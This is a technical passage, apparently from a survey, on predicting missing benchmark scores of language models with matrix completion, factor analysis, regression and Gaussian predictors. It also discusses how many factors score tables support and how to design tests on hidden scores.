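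Candès and Recht proved that this method recovers most low-rank tables perfectly from a small sample of cells. For an n × n table of low rank r, the number of cells required is at most on the order of n^1.2 × r × log n. The proof requires the known cells to be chosen uniformly at random, which they are not in benchmark tables. It also requires the table's information to be spread across many rows and columns. Their counterexample is a table of zeros with a single 1 in one corner. This table has rank 1, but a random sample of 90% of its cells will miss the 1 a tenth of the time, and the sample then contains only zeros. The equivalent in a benchmark table would be an ability that only one model has and only one benchmark measures, and no matrix-completion method could predict the resulting score from the others.

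The theorem also concerns tables without noise, where the completed table should match every known score. Mazumder and colleagues argue that an exact match will almost always overfit real data. Practical versions, including the one that Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested, therefore minimise

½ × sum of squared errors on the known cells + λ × nuclear norm.

The original Soft-Impute, with its shrunken singular values, is an algorithm for solving exactly this problem.

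The nuclear norm of a table equals half the smallest sum of squared factors and loadings that reproduce the table. The ALS penalty is therefore a nuclear-norm penalty in another form, and λ has the same scale in both methods. BenchPress combines a weak penalty (λ = 0.1) with a strict limit of two factors. Nuclear-norm minimisation sets no limit on the rank, so the penalty alone has to prevent overfitting. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried values of λ up to 5, and their selection procedure usually chose 5. The best value may be higher, in which case their results understate how well the method can do.

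### Non-negative factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every factor and loading to be zero or greater, so contributions cannot cancel each other out. *Optimization and expansion of non-negative matrix factorization*, which applies the method to tumour data, shows that NMF can be fitted to the known cells alone and then used to fill in the missing ones from the product of factors and loadings.

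The restriction limits overfitting because it rules out many patterns that an ordinary factor model could fit, but some of those patterns are useful. Describing Model C's lean towards code, for example, required a negative loading on mathematics. NMF has to use separate factors for code and mathematics instead.

Standardised scores are often negative, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos first shift each column until its known scores are all at least zero, and reverse the shift after the fit. If the shift is no larger than necessary, the method cannot predict a score below the lowest known score on that benchmark, so it will overestimate a small model that scores lower than every model already tested.

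### Probabilistic matrix factorisation

Probabilistic matrix factorisation (PMF) derives the penalty from assumptions about probability. Mnih and Salakhutdinov (2007), in *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization*, designed it for sparse and very uneven film ratings. In its basic form, each score is a sum of factors times loadings plus random noise from a normal distribution. The factors and loadings also come from normal distributions, centred on zero. Finding their most probable values turns out to be the same as minimising the penalised squared error, with

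λ = variance of the noise / variance of the factors.

This applies when factors and loadings have the same variance. If that variance is 1, λ = 0.1 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of √0.1, or about 0.32 standard deviations of a benchmark's scores.

The PMF that Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested has the same objective as BenchPress but without the offsets. This changes the predictions for models with few scores. In both methods, the penalty pulls the factors towards zero. When the factors are zero, PMF predicts the benchmark's average, while BenchPress predicts the model's own average standardised score. In the worked example, PMF's prediction would move towards 0 and BenchPress's towards 0.5.

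Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?*, which used a table of scores for 108 vision-language models (models that process both images and text) on 176 datasets. Basic PMF beat simple averages when more than 10% of the cells were known, but did worse than predicting the average score when fewer were known. One of their remedies was to estimate the factors' distributions from the data instead of fixing them in advance.

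Zhao and colleagues also use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method, to draw hundreds of plausible sets of factors and loadings, each with its own predictions, rather than relying on the single most probable set. Salakhutdinov and Mnih explain the reason for this approach in *Bayesian Probabilistic Matrix Factorization using Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, which is that a single best estimate tends to overfit unless the penalty is carefully tuned. Averaging over many plausible fits reduces the influence of any one set of factors that happens to match the noise. The spread of the predictions also gives an estimate of their uncertainty.

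Neural networks can also complete tables, but Zhao and colleagues found them less suitable than PMF for their data and suggest that the networks need more scores. One response is to train a network on other tables first, as *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) does with synthetic data. The paper tests the resulting network, MatrixFormer, on four benchmark tables, including the BenchPress one.

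### Principal components and factor analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts each column's average from a table and then takes the SVD. The BenchPress version of Soft-Impute truncates the SVD of a standardised table, so it is a way of doing PCA with missing scores. PCA finds the components that account for the most variation in the scores. It does not distinguish variation that several benchmarks share from variation that occurs in only one.

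Factor analysis gives each benchmark its own noise term and estimates the size of that noise from the data. PMF is closer to PCA because it assumes the same noise variance for every benchmark. Lawrence and Urtasun (2009), in *Matrix Factorization with GPs*, describe PMF as a Bayesian version of PCA.

If a benchmark's scores barely correlate with those of any other benchmark, PCA may use much of a component to reproduce them, which improves the fit to the known scores but does not help predict anything else. Factor analysis can treat most of that variation as noise. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) criticises PCA-based methods for this reason, arguing that they ignore measurement error and overfit the benchmarks in the table. Kearns's alternative predicts held-out tasks better, but it also treats model size differently, so the comparison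 does not isolate the benefit of separate noise terms.

Separate noise terms also change how much each score counts towards a model's factors. If the factor has a variance of 1, the formula for one factor becomes

factor = sum of (loading × residual / noise variance) / (sum of (loading² / noise variance) + 1).

Suppose a model has a residual of 1 on one benchmark and 0 on another, and both loadings are 1. If both noise variances are 0.5, the factor is 2/(2 + 2 + 1) = 0.4. If the noise variance is 0.1 on the first benchmark and 0.9 on the second, the factor rises to 0.83, because the more precise benchmark gets more weight. If the variances are swapped, it falls to 0.09.

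The difference therefore matters most when a model has few scores and the benchmarks differ greatly in precision, as they often do. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 9 points on a 30-question test and about 0.9 points on a 3,000-question test. When a model has many scores, or all its benchmarks are about equally noisy, the two approaches give similar predictions.

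A drawback of factor analysis in sparse tables is that it must estimate a noise variance for every benchmark. For the BenchPress table, that would mean estimating 133 more numbers, some from only eight scores. Factor analysis was not among the twelve methods Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared, so it is unclear whether the extra precision would outweigh the extra uncertainty.

### Two meanings of "rank 2"

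Zeng and Papailiopoulos use rank 2 for both Soft-Impute and BenchPress, but BenchPress is more flexible. It describes each model with three numbers instead of Soft-Impute's two, because the model's offset acts as another factor.

The total rank also depends on where in the process one counts. Restoring the benchmark levels can add one to the rank, since it adds the same row of levels to every model:

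| | Standardised scores | After restoring the benchmark levels |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-2 Soft-Impute | 2 | Up to 3 |
| Offsets plus two factors | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |

These figures are for a single fit on the logit scale. Converting logits back to percentages is nonlinear, so the final table of percentages may not have low rank. Averaging ten fits can also raise the rank if different starting points lead to different solutions.

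Whether a low-rank model includes offsets affects how to read the claim that benchmark scores are "rank 2". Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose that rank by testing Soft-Impute at different ranks, without offsets, and then used two factors in BenchPress as well. In their rank-2 completed table, the strongest component has loadings of the same sign and broadly similar size on every benchmark, so it acts much like a model offset. Rank-2 Soft-Impute is therefore roughly comparable to a model offset plus one factor, and its success does not show that a low-rank model with offsets needs two factors.

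## How many factors the tables support

When researchers say how many factors a score matrix has, they may mean the number needed to describe the known scores or the number that best predicts hidden scores. These numbers can differ for the same table, because an extra factor always improves the description but can make the predictions worse.

### Measuring how much a factor describes

Take a complete table of N benchmarks and standardise each column to a variance of 1, so that the total variance is N. In a principal component analysis (PCA) of this table, the variance of each component is its eigenvalue, and dividing by N gives its share. If every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share is

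r + (1 − r)/N.

If every pair of n benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the first principal component of the standardized scores explains (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of the variance. For ten benchmarks with correlations of 0.7, that is 73%. If the correlations vary, using their average in the formula gives a lower bound. A large first component therefore mostly shows that the benchmarks correlate strongly. The share also falls as benchmarks are added at the same correlation. With correlations of 0.3, it is 48% for four benchmarks but only 31% for a hundred.

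Researchers use several rules to decide how many components to keep. The simplest is to keep enough to explain a chosen share of the total variance, such as 90%. The Kaiser rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a component explains more variance than a single benchmark does. But in a small sample, even unrelated benchmarks produce some eigenvalues above 1 by chance. Parallel analysis accounts for this by generating many random tables of the same size and keeping only the components whose eigenvalues exceed those of their random counterparts in, for example, 95% of the tables.

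Another measure is the stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance of the first component. This is the reciprocal of the first component's share of the variance, so a stable rank of 1.11 is equivalent to a first component with 90% of the variance.

### What the studies found

Burnell and colleagues used the Hull method, which weighs a factor model's fit against its number of parameters, to choose three factors for their 29 models and 27 tasks. The factors explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. The fit was poor by the usual standards of psychology, scoring 0.70 on an index whose conventional minimum is 0.90. The researchers expected a poor fit with so few models. They checked the number of factors with a Bayesian factor analysis, which also gave three.

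Ilić and Gignac (2024) removed near-duplicates from 3,862 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, leaving 591. According to Kearns, they found a general factor that accounts for 65.6% of the variance, and a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give the general factor's share as 85%, but that figure seems to come from an earlier study by Ilić. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) cites the figure for the Open LLM Leaderboard and GLUE, an older set of language tests. In its own PCA of 77 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, the first component explained nearly 80% of the variance.

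More recent studies also find one large component, but they differ on how many smaller ones there are. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) applied parallel analysis to scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It supported one factor, on which every benchmark loaded above 0.76. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports up to three factors in the WILD dataset by the same method. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a first component that explains about half the variance and a second that is barely larger than chance would produce. Maimon and colleagues kept eight factors, using the Kaiser rule and a threshold of 85% of the variance, but do not claim that eight is the only correct number.

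| Study | Models × benchmarks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 × 27 | Three factors, 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 × 12 | General factor, 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 × 8 | First component about 80%, first three about 97% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 × 44 | Eight factors |
| Epoch AI | Up to 39 benchmarks | First component about 50%, second borderline |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 × 10 | One factor, 75% |
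| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | WILD dataset | First factor almost 70%, up to three factors |
| Smola, MMLU subjects | 5,452 × 57 | Two components for 90% |
| Smola, text-embedding tasks | 263 × 56 | Six components for 90% |
| Smola, pooled leaderboards | 118 × 114 | Eight components for 90% |

Some of these results conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues concluded that language models' capabilities are "not monolithic", yet the average correlation between their tasks was 0.56. By the formula above, the first principal component of the same scores would explain at least 58% of the variance. Their method rotates the factors so that each task depends mainly on one of them, which divides this common variation among three factors. The factors remain correlated, and the correlation between comprehension and reasoning is 0.51.

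### Why the answers differ

The first component's share of the variance depends heavily on the range of models in the table. Suppose each score, before standardisation, is the sum of the model's general ability and a part specific to the benchmark, and that the specific part has a variance of 1. If ability has a variance of 4 across the models, any two benchmarks have a correlation of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. In a group of more similar models, where ability has a variance of 1, the correlation is 0.5. With ten benchmarks, the first component's share falls from 82% to 55%, even though the benchmarks haven't changed. The BenchPress table runs from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to GPT-5.5, so we should expect a dominant general component.

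In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tested how much the improvement of models over time contributes to this range. In a complete table of 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and repeated the analysis on the residuals. The share fell to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. Progress over time therefore inflates the general component but does not fully explain it, at least in this small sample. Adjusting for release date does not remove differences in size and cost, which can be large even among models released on the same day.

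Krakauer also argues that the general component has weakened since models began to reason at length before answering. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. But four models can differ along at most three components, and Krakauer acknowledges that they are too few to confirm a second factor. When Krakauer instead added the models one at a time to a growing sample, the share on these four benchmarks never fell below 90%. This sample contains both weak and strong models, which helps keep the general component large.

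The choice of benchmarks also affects how many components are needed and how large the first one is. Smola needed two components to reach 90% on MMLU, whose 57 subjects all use the same multiple-choice format. The text-embedding tasks and the pooled leaderboards, which cover more varied work, needed six and eight respectively. The pooled table is also less than a third full, and errors in estimating its correlations may add components. Epoch AI's table includes tests of video, computer use and games, which may be why its first component is smaller than most.

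Epoch AI had to fill the empty cells before running PCA, so it estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. This can strengthen patterns already in the table, so a component that is only borderline afterward is weak evidence of a second factor.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos avoided filling cells by taking blocks of the BenchPress table with no gaps. Such blocks are small, because few models have scores on the same benchmarks:

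| Benchmarks | Models | Most components possible | First component | First two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 4 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 7 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 6 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 5 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

Two components explain more than 90% of the variance in every block, but small blocks make a high percentage easier to reach. With six models, subtracting each benchmark's average leaves at most five components, so the first two must explain at least 40% of the variance even if the scores are pure noise. The only block with more than 11 models has just four benchmarks, and a single component explains more than 90% of its variance. These blocks are good evidence for a dominant general component, but they provide little evidence about whether the full table of 133 benchmarks has additional factors.

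Correlations from a few models are unreliable too. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that pairs of benchmarks often share only 5 to 12 models. If two benchmarks share five models and have an observed correlation of 0.8, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.99. Among unrelated pairs that share five models, about one in twenty would show a correlation above 0.88 or below −0.88. A table with 133 benchmarks has 8,778 pairs, so its strongest correlations, such as the 0.99 between GDPval and WideSearch, are likely to include many overestimates. Analyses that rely on such pairs can find common factors where there are none.

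Finally, the scale of the scores can create a factor. Suppose three models differ in a single ability, and take an easy benchmark and a hard one:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 50% (logit 0) | 2% (logit −4) |
| Middle model | 88% (logit 2) | 12% (logit −2) |
| Strong model | 98% (logit 4) | 50% (logit 0) |

In logits, each step up adds 2 on both benchmarks, so one factor reproduces the table exactly. In percentages, the first step adds 38 points on the easy benchmark and 10 on the hard one, and the second step adds 10 and 38. No single factor reproduces this pattern, so a PCA of the percentages finds a second component that separates easy benchmarks from hard ones. An analyst might mistake this component for a difference between two kinds of ability.

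### How many factors predict hidden scores best

A factor can be real and still make predictions worse, because the method has to estimate it from limited data. Suppose a second factor accounts for 5% of the variance in a benchmark's scores and noise accounts for 30%. Leaving out the factor adds 0.05 to the squared error. Including it requires estimating the model's value on the factor from its known scores, which adds about 0.30/m if there are m equally informative scores and the loadings are already known. With four known scores, this is 0.075, which is worse than leaving the factor out; with 15, it is 0.02, which is better. In practice the loadings also have errors, which raises the number of scores needed.

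With four known scores, a penalty with the best amount of shrinkage would reduce the added error from 0.075 to 0.03, and the factor would then be worth including. The best number of factors for prediction therefore depends on the fitting method and the number of known scores, as well as on the models.

To estimate how many factors the tables support, Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran Soft-Impute at several ranks and measured the MedAPE on hidden scores. Rank 2 had the lowest error, both in percentages and in logits, and higher ranks did worse. Their Soft-Impute has no penalty, so a method that shrinks its factors might benefit from more of them. MedAPE is also a median, so it may not reflect a factor that greatly improves a minority of predictions.

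The method might be copying scores from a close relative of the model, such as the next version in the same series. To test this, the newest 17 models, a fifth of the total, were removed from the training table. Each model's remaining scores were then predicted separately from the older models and two-thirds of its own scores. In logits, rank 2 was still the best. In percentages, ranks 1, 2 and 3 had similar errors with overlapping confidence intervals, so the data did not distinguish between one factor and three.

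The sweep is better evidence for a small number of factors than the complete blocks are, because it uses the whole table and tests predictions. Since Soft-Impute has no model offsets, the sweep supports a general level for each model plus one further pattern that the method can estimate well enough to use. It does not show that the models have only two abilities.

In the WILD results, parallel analysis supported up to three factors, but two factors, or more than three, sometimes predicted scores better than three did. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* still uses three in its main results, to avoid choosing the number based on performance on the test data.

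Smola tested how well the correlations in a score table predict the scores of other models. He chose five benchmarks and used their correlations with the others to predict the remaining scores of held-out models. He then compared the R-squared the predictions would have if the estimated correlations were exactly right with the R-squared they actually had. On MMLU, with thousands of models and no missing scores, the expected value was 0.921 and the actual value was 0.920. On an earlier BenchPress table of 83 models and 49 benchmarks, the expected value was 0.756 but the actual value was −0.085, which is slightly worse than guessing each benchmark's average. Strong correlations in a sparse table can therefore fail to carry over to other models. The result cannot be used to judge BenchPress, because Smola's predictor does not limit the number of factors.

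### Rotation and the names of factors

Two studies can agree on the number of factors but describe those factors differently. As the Model C example in the first section showed, general ability and a lean towards code can give the same predictions as mathematical ability and coding ability, so hidden scores cannot show which description is right.

Each method selects one of these descriptions by convention. PCA makes its first component as large as possible, which favours a general factor. Maimon and colleagues use varimax, a rotation designed to give each benchmark a few large loadings and many small ones. Burnell and colleagues use oblimin, which has a similar purpose but lets the factors correlate. They report that varimax gives much the same result, but both rotations favour separate abilities over a general one.

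The general component is the easiest to interpret because it closely tracks an average of the scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos computed theirs from a table with the missing scores filled in, so they also compared it with the reported scores alone, and it correlated positively with 131 of the 133 benchmarks. These correlations do not explain why some models have higher values. Kearns argues that general factors of this kind are largely stand-ins for model size, but in Ilić and Gignac's data, size explained only about 25% of the variation in the general factor.

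There is much less agreement about the second factor:

| Study | Name | Pattern of loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Reasoning | Emphasises mathematics and code |
| Krakauer | Execution versus reasoning | School arithmetic and short coding tasks against competition mathematics and graduate-level science |
| Epoch AI | "Claudiness" | Computer use and office tasks against vision and the hardest mathematics |
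| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | Domain lean | Code and long documents against web search and competition mathematics |

Epoch AI chose the factor's name after a colleague remarked that the loadings described Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. In the BenchPress table, four of the five models at the code end are also versions of Claude, and hard mathematics is at the opposite end in both studies. But the studies differ on agent tasks, with computer use at the Claude end for Epoch AI and web search at the opposite end for Zeng and Papailiopoulos.

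Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that the code side of their second factor matches the components that Ruan and colleagues found. The match is only partial, since mathematics and code are on the same side in the older study and on opposite sides in the newer one. The models and benchmarks also changed almost completely between the two studies. The BenchPress factor may partly reflect the age of the models and benchmarks. The end opposite code includes two mathematics competitions held in 2026, while the models at the code end date from 2024 and 2025. The method may have estimated many of those models' scores on the newest benchmarks.

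Krakauer's second component might partly reflect differences in benchmark difficulty. The two "execution" benchmarks, GSM8K and HumanEval, are easier than the two "reasoning" benchmarks, MATH and GPQA Diamond, and the analysis used percentage scores. Under these conditions, a single ability can produce two components, as the example of the easy and hard benchmarks showed.

PCA requires its components to be uncorrelated, so if every loading on the first component is positive, the second must have both positive and negative loadings, whatever the benchmarks measure. These mixed signs alone therefore don't show a trade-off, in which improving one skill worsens another. A negative loading for mathematics means only that models with high values on the second factor do worse in mathematics than their general level would suggest, and they may still be good at it.

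The same arithmetic affects Krakauer's analysis of what remains after removing the general component. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer treats as a sign of specialised abilities that the general one had masked. But if five benchmarks are all equally correlated and share no specialised abilities, removing the first component leaves every pair with a correlation of −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25. The average is therefore almost exactly the value expected without such abilities. Individual correlations far from −0.25, such as +0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond, are more informative, but they come from only 19 models. This pair's correlation was also unstable, falling from 0.92 among models released up to March 2024 to 0.13 among those released in the next six months.

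Researchers usually name a factor by looking at the benchmarks with the highest loadings. Maimon and colleagues had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 propose names from summaries of those benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues labelled the ability that each task was meant to test, then compared these labels with the loadings. Their "reasoning" factor only partly fits its name. Mathematics problems load strongly on it, but so do BBQ, a test of social bias, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Two tasks labelled as deductive reasoning have loadings of only 0.40 and 0.28. Burnell and colleagues suggest that the factor may represent complex inductive reasoning. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they formed it after seeing the loadings.

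A stronger test would be to predict a new benchmark's loadings from the name before anyone runs it, or to train a model on one skill and check that only the corresponding factor changes. Zhang and colleagues, cited by Zeng and Papailiopoulos, provide some indirect evidence about training by connecting the second factor to how much a model has practised the kind of task in a benchmark. That would mean the factor partly reflects what developers chose to train for.

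Epoch AI draws a similar conclusion about Claudiness. It contrasts a "deep" explanation of the general component, in which one underlying ability improves performance on everything, with a "contingent" one, in which developers improve many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Both would produce highly correlated scores. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics, which Epoch AI takes as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. It proposes testing whether the general component still predicts models' scores on something unusual that they have not been trained for, but outsiders rarely know what a model has been trained on.

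## Other simple predictors and how they are tested on hidden scores

Averages, comparisons with similar models and ordinary regressions can also predict a score from the rest of the table, and they are simpler than a factor model. If one of them predicts hidden scores equally well, the factors have not improved the predictions.

### Averages, neighbours and regressions

Suppose a model has standardised scores of 1.0 on Benchmark 1 and 0.4 on Benchmark 2 but no score on Benchmark 3, while earlier models have scores on all three. Across those earlier models, Benchmark 3 has a correlation of 0.8 with Benchmark 1 and 0.6 with Benchmark 2, and Benchmarks 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.5 with each other.

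The benchmark mean predicts the benchmark's average score for every model, which is 0 on the standardised scale. The model mean predicts the model's own average standardised score, here 0.7. BenchPress would make the same prediction as the model mean without its two factors.

Nearest-neighbour methods predict a missing score using only the most similar benchmarks or models. One version finds the benchmarks that correlate most with the target and averages the model's scores on them, weighted by correlation. If two benchmarks have correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 with the target, and the model scores 1.0 and 0.4 on them, the prediction is (0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.4)/(0.8 + 0.6) = 0.74. The other version finds the models whose scores are closest to the target model's on the benchmarks they share, and averages their scores on the target benchmark. In the versions Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested, both methods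 use the benchmark mean if no neighbour has the necessary score.

Averaging over neighbouring benchmarks ignores the strength of the correlation when there is only one neighbour. The weight cancels out, so a score of 1.0 on that neighbour leads to a prediction of 1.0 whether the correlation is 0.9 or 0.2. Regression avoids this because, on standardised scores, the slope of a one-variable regression equals the correlation. The prediction from Benchmark 1 is therefore 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8, and the prediction from Benchmark 2 is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's BenchReg method averages such predictions, weighting each by its regression's R-squared. In the example the R-squared values are 0.64 and 0.36, which gives 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.24 = 0.60.

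BenchReg uses at most seven predictor benchmarks, each of which must share at least five models with the target benchmark and reach a minimum R-squared. If a model has no score on any of these predictors, BenchReg leaves the cell blank. ModelReg does the same with rows, predicting one model's scores from those of similar models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos preferred separate regressions to a joint one because most pairs of benchmarks share too few models to estimate several coefficients at once.

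Simple regressions have also done well on a related problem, predicting a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a few of the questions. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* compares 11 methods on 19 benchmarks and finds that a regression on a random sample of questions beats most of the others.

### The Gaussian predictor

Averaging separate regressions ignores how the predictor benchmarks relate to one another. The Gaussian predictor takes this into account. It treats a model's standardised scores as a draw from a multivariate normal distribution with mean 0 and correlation matrix R, and predicts the unknown scores by their average given the known ones:

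predicted z_T = R_TA (R_AA)⁻¹ z_A.

Here z_A lists the known scores, R_AA holds the correlations among the known benchmarks, and R_TA holds those between the unknown benchmarks and the known ones. The inverse of R_AA corrects for overlap between the known benchmarks. In the example, it turns the correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 into weights of 0.667 and 0.267, so the prediction is 0.667 × 1.0 + 0.267 × 0.4 = 0.77.

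| Predictor | Known scores 1.0 and 0.4 | Known scores 1.0 and 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark mean | 0 | 0 |
| Model mean | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Nearest benchmarks | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Averaged regressions | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Gaussian | 0.77 | 0.93 |

In the last column, the separate regressions predict 0.8 and 0.6, and the Gaussian prediction is higher than both. Each regression's prediction stays close to zero because a single score is weak evidence. Two high scores are stronger evidence, but the average of the two predictions can't exceed the larger one.

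The same approach gives the uncertainty of a prediction. The remaining variance is 1 − R_TA (R_AA)⁻¹ R_AT. In the example this is 0.31, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.55.

The formula does not require normally distributed scores. Smola rejected normality for all 57 MMLU subjects and all 56 text-embedding tasks, but with the correct means and correlations, the formula is still the linear predictor with the smallest expected squared error. Smola also adds 0.01 to each diagonal entry of R_AA. Without this small ridge penalty, two nearly identical benchmarks could get huge weights of opposite sign.

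R is hard to estimate from a table with gaps. The pairwise method calculates each correlation from the models that have both scores. Because each pair involves a different group of models, the estimates can contradict one another. For example, if Benchmark 1 has a correlation of 0.9 with each of two others, those two must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other, but the pairwise estimate can be lower. Smola corrects such contradictions by adjusting the matrix.

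For sparse tables, Smola uses expectation maximisation (EM) instead. EM starts from a rough estimate of R, fills in each model's missing scores with the Gaussian formula, and recalculates the means and correlations from the completed table, adjusting for the uncertainty in the filled-in scores. It repeats these steps until R stops changing. EM assumes that, given the known scores, whether a score is missing does not depend on its value, which Smola considers unlikely for benchmark tables.

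### A factor model as a constrained Gaussian predictor

A factor model is also a Gaussian predictor, but it allows only certain correlation matrices. Suppose one factor with a variance of 1 drives all the scores, and each benchmark has its own independent noise. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.82, 0.61 and 0.98 reproduce the three correlations in the example. The one-factor formula with separate noise terms estimates the AI model's factor value at 0.79, so it predicts 0.98 × 0.79 = 0.77 for Benchmark 3, the same as before.

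With several factors, the matrix is

R = VVᵀ + Ψ,

where V holds the loadings and Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances. If every noise variance equals λ, substituting this into the Gaussian formula gives

predicted z_T = V_T (V_AᵀV_A + λI)⁻¹ V_Aᵀ z_A.

The part after V_T is the ridge regression that alternating least squares uses to find a model's factors. So with the loadings fixed, probabilistic matrix factorisation is a Gaussian predictor with covariance matrix VVᵀ + λI. BenchPress applies the same formula to the scores after subtracting the offsets.

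One factor can match the three correlations in the example exactly, but four benchmarks have six correlations and only four loadings. The model then requires r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃, which real correlations satisfy only roughly. For the 133 BenchPress benchmarks, an unrestricted matrix has 8,778 correlations to estimate, while two factors have 266 loadings. The restriction should help in sparse tables, where most individual correlations are unreliable. In a full table with thousands of models, the unrestricted matrix can capture close links between particular benchmarks that two factors would miss.

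### Ways of hiding scores

The measured accuracy of all these methods depends on which scores the researcher hides:

| Hidden scores | Question the test answers |
|---|---|
| Random cells | Can the method fill typical gaps in the table? |
| Part of each model's row | Can it complete the results of a model already in the table? |
| Whole models, except for a few input scores | Does it work for a model that played no part in the fit? |
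| All models from one family or developer | Does it work without close relatives of the model? |
| A group of related benchmarks | Does it work without similar benchmarks? |
| Models released after a date | Would it have worked at the time? |

The first two designs are similar, but hiding random cells can by chance leave a model with almost no known scores. Hiding a fixed share of each model's scores prevents this.

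Which near-duplicates leak information depends on how the scores are hidden. If a researcher hides random cells, a sibling of the target model may still have a score on the same benchmark, and the target model may have a score on another version of that benchmark. Hiding whole model families prevents only the first kind of leak, and hiding groups of related benchmarks prevents only the second. A low error in one design therefore does not guarantee a low error in another.

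Smola's results show how much this can matter. He predicted the scores of held-out models from five benchmarks, first with random groups of models held out and then with one family at a time:

| Table | Random models | One family at a time | One group of benchmarks at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Pooled leaderboards | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

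The figures are R-squared values, averaged over the hidden scores in slightly different ways. For the text-embedding tasks, R-squared for individual families ranged from 0.32 to 0.87.

For the last column, Smola chose the five inputs from outside the target's group. He kept the earlier models' scores on the group, because the correlations and loadings used to predict the target are computed from them. Most groups in the pooled table consist of benchmarks from the same leaderboard, but the copies of MMLU from different leaderboards form their own group. The drop from 0.61 to 0.28 suggests that much of the accuracy on this table comes from closely related benchmarks.

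Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, tested a low-rank method based on BenchPress on 18 HELM tasks, with half of the cells known. When predicting a model's scores, they excluded all other models from the same developer. The method's mean absolute error was 10.5 points with 93 models and 13.9 points with ten. These errors are not comparable with the BenchPress figure of 4.63, which is a median from a larger table that still contains the developer's other models. A method that also compares the text of the models' answers had an error of 12.0 points with ten models, but with 93 its error was almost the same as the low-rank method's.

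Preparing the data can also leak information about the hidden scores. If a researcher standardises a column before hiding any scores, the hidden scores affect the column's mean and spread. In a column with four visible scores and one hidden score, the hidden score would have a fifth of the weight in the mean. BenchPress avoids this by standardising with only the visible scores.

Even a test without leaks may not represent the scores that are actually missing. Helm and colleagues hid scores at random, but they point out that which scores are missing in practice depends on the developer, the release date and how well people expect the model to do.

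### Choosing settings and counting blank cells

Most of these methods have settings, such as the number of neighbours or the strength of a penalty. Choosing the setting with the lowest error on the hidden scores makes the method look more accurate than it is. For example, if ten settings are equally good and their measured errors vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the lowest of the ten will on average be about 0.15 points too low.

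Nested selection prevents this by hiding scores twice. In the BenchPress comparison, Zeng and Papailiopoulos first set aside the test scores. They then hid some of the remaining scores, fitted every setting without them, and kept the setting with the lowest MedAPE on these validation scores. They measured its error on the test scores only after choosing it.

BenchPress and Soft-Impute both use the rank that did best in the earlier test on hidden scores, which may give them a slight advantage.

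Even with nested selection, a method can still look more accurate by skipping difficult cells. Suppose one method misses five hidden scores by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 20 points. Its median error is 4. If a second method makes the same predictions but leaves the last cell blank, its median error is 3.5, although it provides less information.

Choosing settings by median error can favour settings that leave more scores unpredicted. With three neighbours and a probit scale, ModelReg predicted 60% of the hidden scores, compared with about 82% with seven neighbours. A fair comparison involving a method with missing predictions would score both methods on the cells that both predict, or fill the gaps with a fallback such as the benchmark mean.

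### The BenchPress comparison

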